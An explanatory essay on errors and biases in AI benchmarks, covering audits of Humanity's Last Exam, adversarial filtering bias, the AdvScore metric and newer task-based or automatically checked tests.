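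They argue that a single reviewer can easily be wrong. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an important source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some questions draw on a writer's unpublished laboratory experience, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

These are fair points about how to count errors, but they are less reassuring about the exam. If a correct answer depends on an unpublished observation, other experts cannot confirm it, and a model that follows the published literature may be marked wrong. Discussing objections with the question's writer also has a drawback, because the writer knows the question best but has a reason to defend it.

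*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, found more problems. Experts checked all 2,500 questions with help from language models, accepting 668 unchanged and correcting 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, often because they lacked the specialist knowledge needed. Many corrections changed only the written solution, which does not affect scores, so the 73% of questions that were corrected or left unsettled should not all be counted as wrong.

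The scores give a better idea of how many corrections mattered. Correcting the questions or reference answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 38 points on the affected questions and by about 10 points on all the text-only questions. The affected questions must therefore be about 26% of the text-only questions, and most other models' results give nearly the same share. Some of these corrections fixed notation that may not have misled anyone, but some of the unsettled questions are probably faulty too.

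One corrected question was about speeding up a language model by having a second model draft text for the first to accept or reject. It asked how often the first model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than 100%, because small numerical differences between computer operations could affect the result. The method itself guarantees 100%, so the correct answer was marked wrong.

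After correction, the affected questions were easier than the rest of the exam. Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of them right, compared with roughly 24% of the other questions. The other six models for which Zhai and colleagues give full results also did better on the corrected questions, though Gemini 3 Pro did only slightly better. This would be expected if many of the corrected questions had originally passed the filter because of their mistakes rather than their difficulty. But the reviewers had seen models' answers, so they may have been more likely to notice an error, or to accept a new answer, when several models agreed. That would also make the corrected questions look easy.

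The mistakes lowered all seven models' scores but did not change their ranking. They also exaggerated some gaps, such as Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, which was 7 points on the original text-only exam and 5 on the corrected one.

### From 8% to 55% in about eighteen months

| Model | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | Full exam |
| o1 | 8.0% | Full exam |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | Full exam |
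| GPT-5 | 25.3% | Full exam |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | Text only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.9% | Text only |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Text only |

The last two scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which covers 2,158 questions. They predate Claude Fable 5.1, so the best score in late 2026 is probably higher. When Fable 5 refused a question, the older Opus 4.8 answered in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* had earlier reported a score of 53% for Fable 5, already a record, although it refused 9% of the questions.

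Fable 5's score of 55.5% understates its accuracy on the sound questions, because some of the official answers are wrong. If 15% are wrong and a model gets no credit for answering those questions correctly, the highest score it can earn with correct answers is 85%, and Fable 5 has correctly answered about 65% of the sound questions. If 25% are wrong, it has correctly answered 74%. As models approach the maximum score, errors in the exam will account for a larger share of their remaining failures, as physicists found when they reviewed other tests in 2026.

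The organisers kept the private set partly to detect models that had learned the public questions. They also planned a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach the limit set by the exam's errors.

### Tests penalise the models used to build them

The lowest scores in the table belong to models that were used to select the questions. GPT-4o was one of them, and it scored above zero mainly because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Comparing its 2.7% with the score of a model that was not used this way therefore exaggerates the difference between the two models.

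Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of bias with 18 language models and four ordinary datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used AFLite, a program that removes questions that are easy for one chosen model. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on that model's internal representations of random subsets of the questions. It removes the questions that most classifiers get right, then repeats the process with the rest.

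Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, a sentence-inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. But the models' ranking depended on which model did the filtering. A model trained from the same starting point as the filter model almost always dropped several places, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking.

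The filter also tended to keep disputed questions. Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI question, and they had agreed less on the questions that remained when the filter model was stronger. Some of these questions may be hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Some of the changes in ranking may also be noise, since small differences in accuracy can reorder models that all score close to chance.

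Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in questions written by people. On the last two rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, most models did about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa, the model the writers had targeted, did markedly worse. They drew only a tentative conclusion because they had so few target models to study. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) later reported that model rankings were also unstable with a third method, in which a program rewords existing examples to make a model fail.

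They suggest that filtering with several different models might spread the penalty more evenly, but would not stop disputed questions from being selected. Humanity's Last Exam used six models, but four came from OpenAI, and later OpenAI models may have inherited some of their weaknesses. GPT-5 still had the highest score in the organisers' 2026 paper, so any inherited penalty was small compared with the progress between generations. Newer models may also have an advantage, because their developers could see the public questions.

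### Rewarding questions that people can answer

A question that a model fails is more informative if people can answer it, because that helps rule out a faulty question. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turned this idea into a score called AdvScore. It builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The probability that test-taker *i* answers question *j* correctly is

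*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γⱼ*(*βᵢ* − *θⱼ*)))

- *βᵢ* is the test-taker's skill, whether a person or a model.
- *θⱼ* is the question's difficulty. A test-taker whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.
- *γⱼ* is the question's discriminability, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with skill.

A computer estimates all three from a table of who answered which questions correctly. Discriminability helps to identify bad questions. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the US state or the country, so a skilled test-taker may do no better than an unskilled one, and its estimated discriminability, *γ*, will be close to zero. The percentage of correct answers alone could not distinguish this question from a hard but clear one.

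Sung and colleagues then calculate AdvScore in three steps:

1. They take the average skill of the above-average people and of the above-average models, and subtract the models' probability of a correct answer from the people's. This is the margin, *μ*.
2. They divide the margin by 1 + *δ*, where *δ* measures how much the probability of a correct answer varies among the most skilled people. This lowers the score of questions that may be ambiguous.
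3. They multiply by 1 + *κ*, where *κ* runs from 0 to 1 and rises with discriminability. With the formula above, *κ* works out as 1 − e^(−*γ*) when *γ* is positive.

Suppose the skilled people have a skill of 1, the skilled models have a skill of 0, and a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discriminability of 2. The people have a 73% chance of answering correctly and the models 27%, so the margin is 0.46. If *δ* is 0.1, the discount lowers this to 0.42. Since *κ* is about 0.86, the final AdvScore is 0.78.

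The researchers used the score to reward the writers of AdvQA, a new set of 182 questions. They recruited experienced trivia writers because crowdworkers had often produced ambiguous questions in earlier trials. An online tool showed the writers how several models responded as they typed, and editors then removed poor questions. One question asks which play you get by taking four from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Barnard and Smith are two of the Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is *Three Sisters*. This is still close to a trick question, but a person with some general knowledge can solve it and recognise that the answer is right.

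Quiz teams, crowdworkers and ten models, the newest from 2024, answered the AdvQA questions. AdvQA had an average AdvScore of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for TrickMe, an earlier set of adversarial quiz questions. Two other sets had negative scores, meaning the models did better than the people. TrickMe's score had fallen sharply since 2020 as the researchers added newer models, while AdvQA's had fallen the least.

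These scores depend on which people answer the questions. Bamboogle, the set with the lowest score (−0.21), used crowdworkers' answers. In one example, the human answer to a question about who directed the highest-grossing film was "No idea", while GPT-4 named James Cameron. If a team of film enthusiasts had answered instead, the same questions might have looked much harder for models than for people.

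### When few people can answer either

AdvScore works best when skilled people can answer most of the questions. With the skills and discriminability from the example above, the margin almost disappears as questions become harder:

| Question difficulty | People's chance | Models' chance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 2 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.2 points |

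A valid question about hummingbird anatomy would get about the same score as a question with a wrong official answer, because hardly anyone in a general sample would give the official answer to either.

AdvScore also has a problem when models become more skilled than people. Its formula gives each test-taker a single skill level for the whole set of questions. As long as discriminability is positive, the test-taker with more skill has the better chance on every question, so the margin always has the same sign. Once the skilled models overtake the skilled people on average, every question gets a negative AdvScore, including those on which people still do better. A version with separate skills for different kinds of question could avoid this, but it would need more data.

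Researchers could instead ask specialists to answer questions in their own fields. But if only a few people know enough to attempt a question, their answers give a very rough estimate of its difficulty, and the measure of disagreement means little. Nobody seems to have collected such answers for Humanity's Last Exam on a large scale. The Stanford AIMS Lab's dataset of answers to the exam covers 1,792 questions, but all 19 test-takers are AI models, so researchers can't use it to calculate AdvScore, which requires human answers.

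Item response theory could still help find bad questions. If stronger models do worse on a question than weaker ones, the official answer may be wrong. The Stanford data are thin, because only 39% of the possible answers are available, or answers from about seven models per question. Models' confidence may be another clue. Zhai and colleagues report a strong association between confidence and errors in the question or official answer, so auditors could start with questions on which several models confidently give the same "wrong" answer.

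Humanity's Last Exam in effect dropped the requirement that people be able to answer a question, and instead required experts to accept the writer's answer. This allows much harder questions, but it relies on reviewers having enough time and knowledge to check them.

### Long tasks, private problems and answers a program can check

Several newer tests rely less on short questions with a single official answer. Artificial Analysis runs versions of the first four in the table below. The last, *VeRA* (2026), uses programs to produce new versions of mathematics problems and calculate their answers.

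| Test | Task for the model | What the human authors must provide | How the result is judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work from 44 occupations | Realistic assignments, which take experience of the job | Blind comparison of two models' work |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 120 private legal tasks in 24 practice areas | Case documents and criteria for good work | A language model checks each criterion |
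| CritPt | 71 research-level physics challenges | New problems and reliable answers that are not already public | Comparison with the private answer |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 technical tasks on a computer | A working environment, clear instructions and tests | Programs test the result |
| *VeRA* | Variants of competition mathematics problems | Expert audits of the questions and calculated answers | Comparison with the calculated answer |

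None of these tests requires writers to fool a model, so they can choose tasks that matter in a job or a field of research. This avoids the bias that comes from selecting for one model's failures. A lawyer who writes a task for the legal benchmark has to assemble a believable case and decide in advance what a good memo must contain, even if it takes an approach the lawyer would not have taken. A vague grading criterion can distort scores as much as a wrong answer in an exam's answer key.

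Long tasks take a lot of work to write, so these tests tend to be small. At a score of 50%, a test of 71 problems has a standard error of about 6 points from the random selection of questions, compared with 1 point for a test of 2,500. One faulty problem also changes the score on the smaller test by 1.4 points. A test this small can reliably rank two models only if they differ by a lot.

Automatic checks do not remove the need for experts, because a program can calculate the right answer to a different question from the one in the text. Terminal-Bench needed changes to its environments and instructions because some failures had been due to the test and not the model. In *VeRA*, experts audited 2,299 problems that the system had made harder. They accepted 1,733 at first, found something wrong with the rest, roughly a quarter, and accepted 454 of those after repairs.

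The simpler variants did much better: all 220 in the audit passed. For the 209 that the system had newly generated, this result still allows an error rate of up to 1.4% (at 95% confidence). But variants of the same problem share an answer program, so one bug could affect several of them. Counting each of the 149 groups of variants once raises the limit to 2.0%.

Keeping expert-written problems private prevents models from memorising them, but the problems can still become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems written by mathematicians.

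In mathematics, authors can set problems that they don't know how to solve. They can state an open problem in a formal language and let a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, accept or reject the model's proof. The author needs no reference answer, and no reviewer has to follow the whole argument. OpenAI says that Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems. With this method, people mainly have to choose a problem worth solving and check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, since one missing condition can make a famous conjecture trivial or false.
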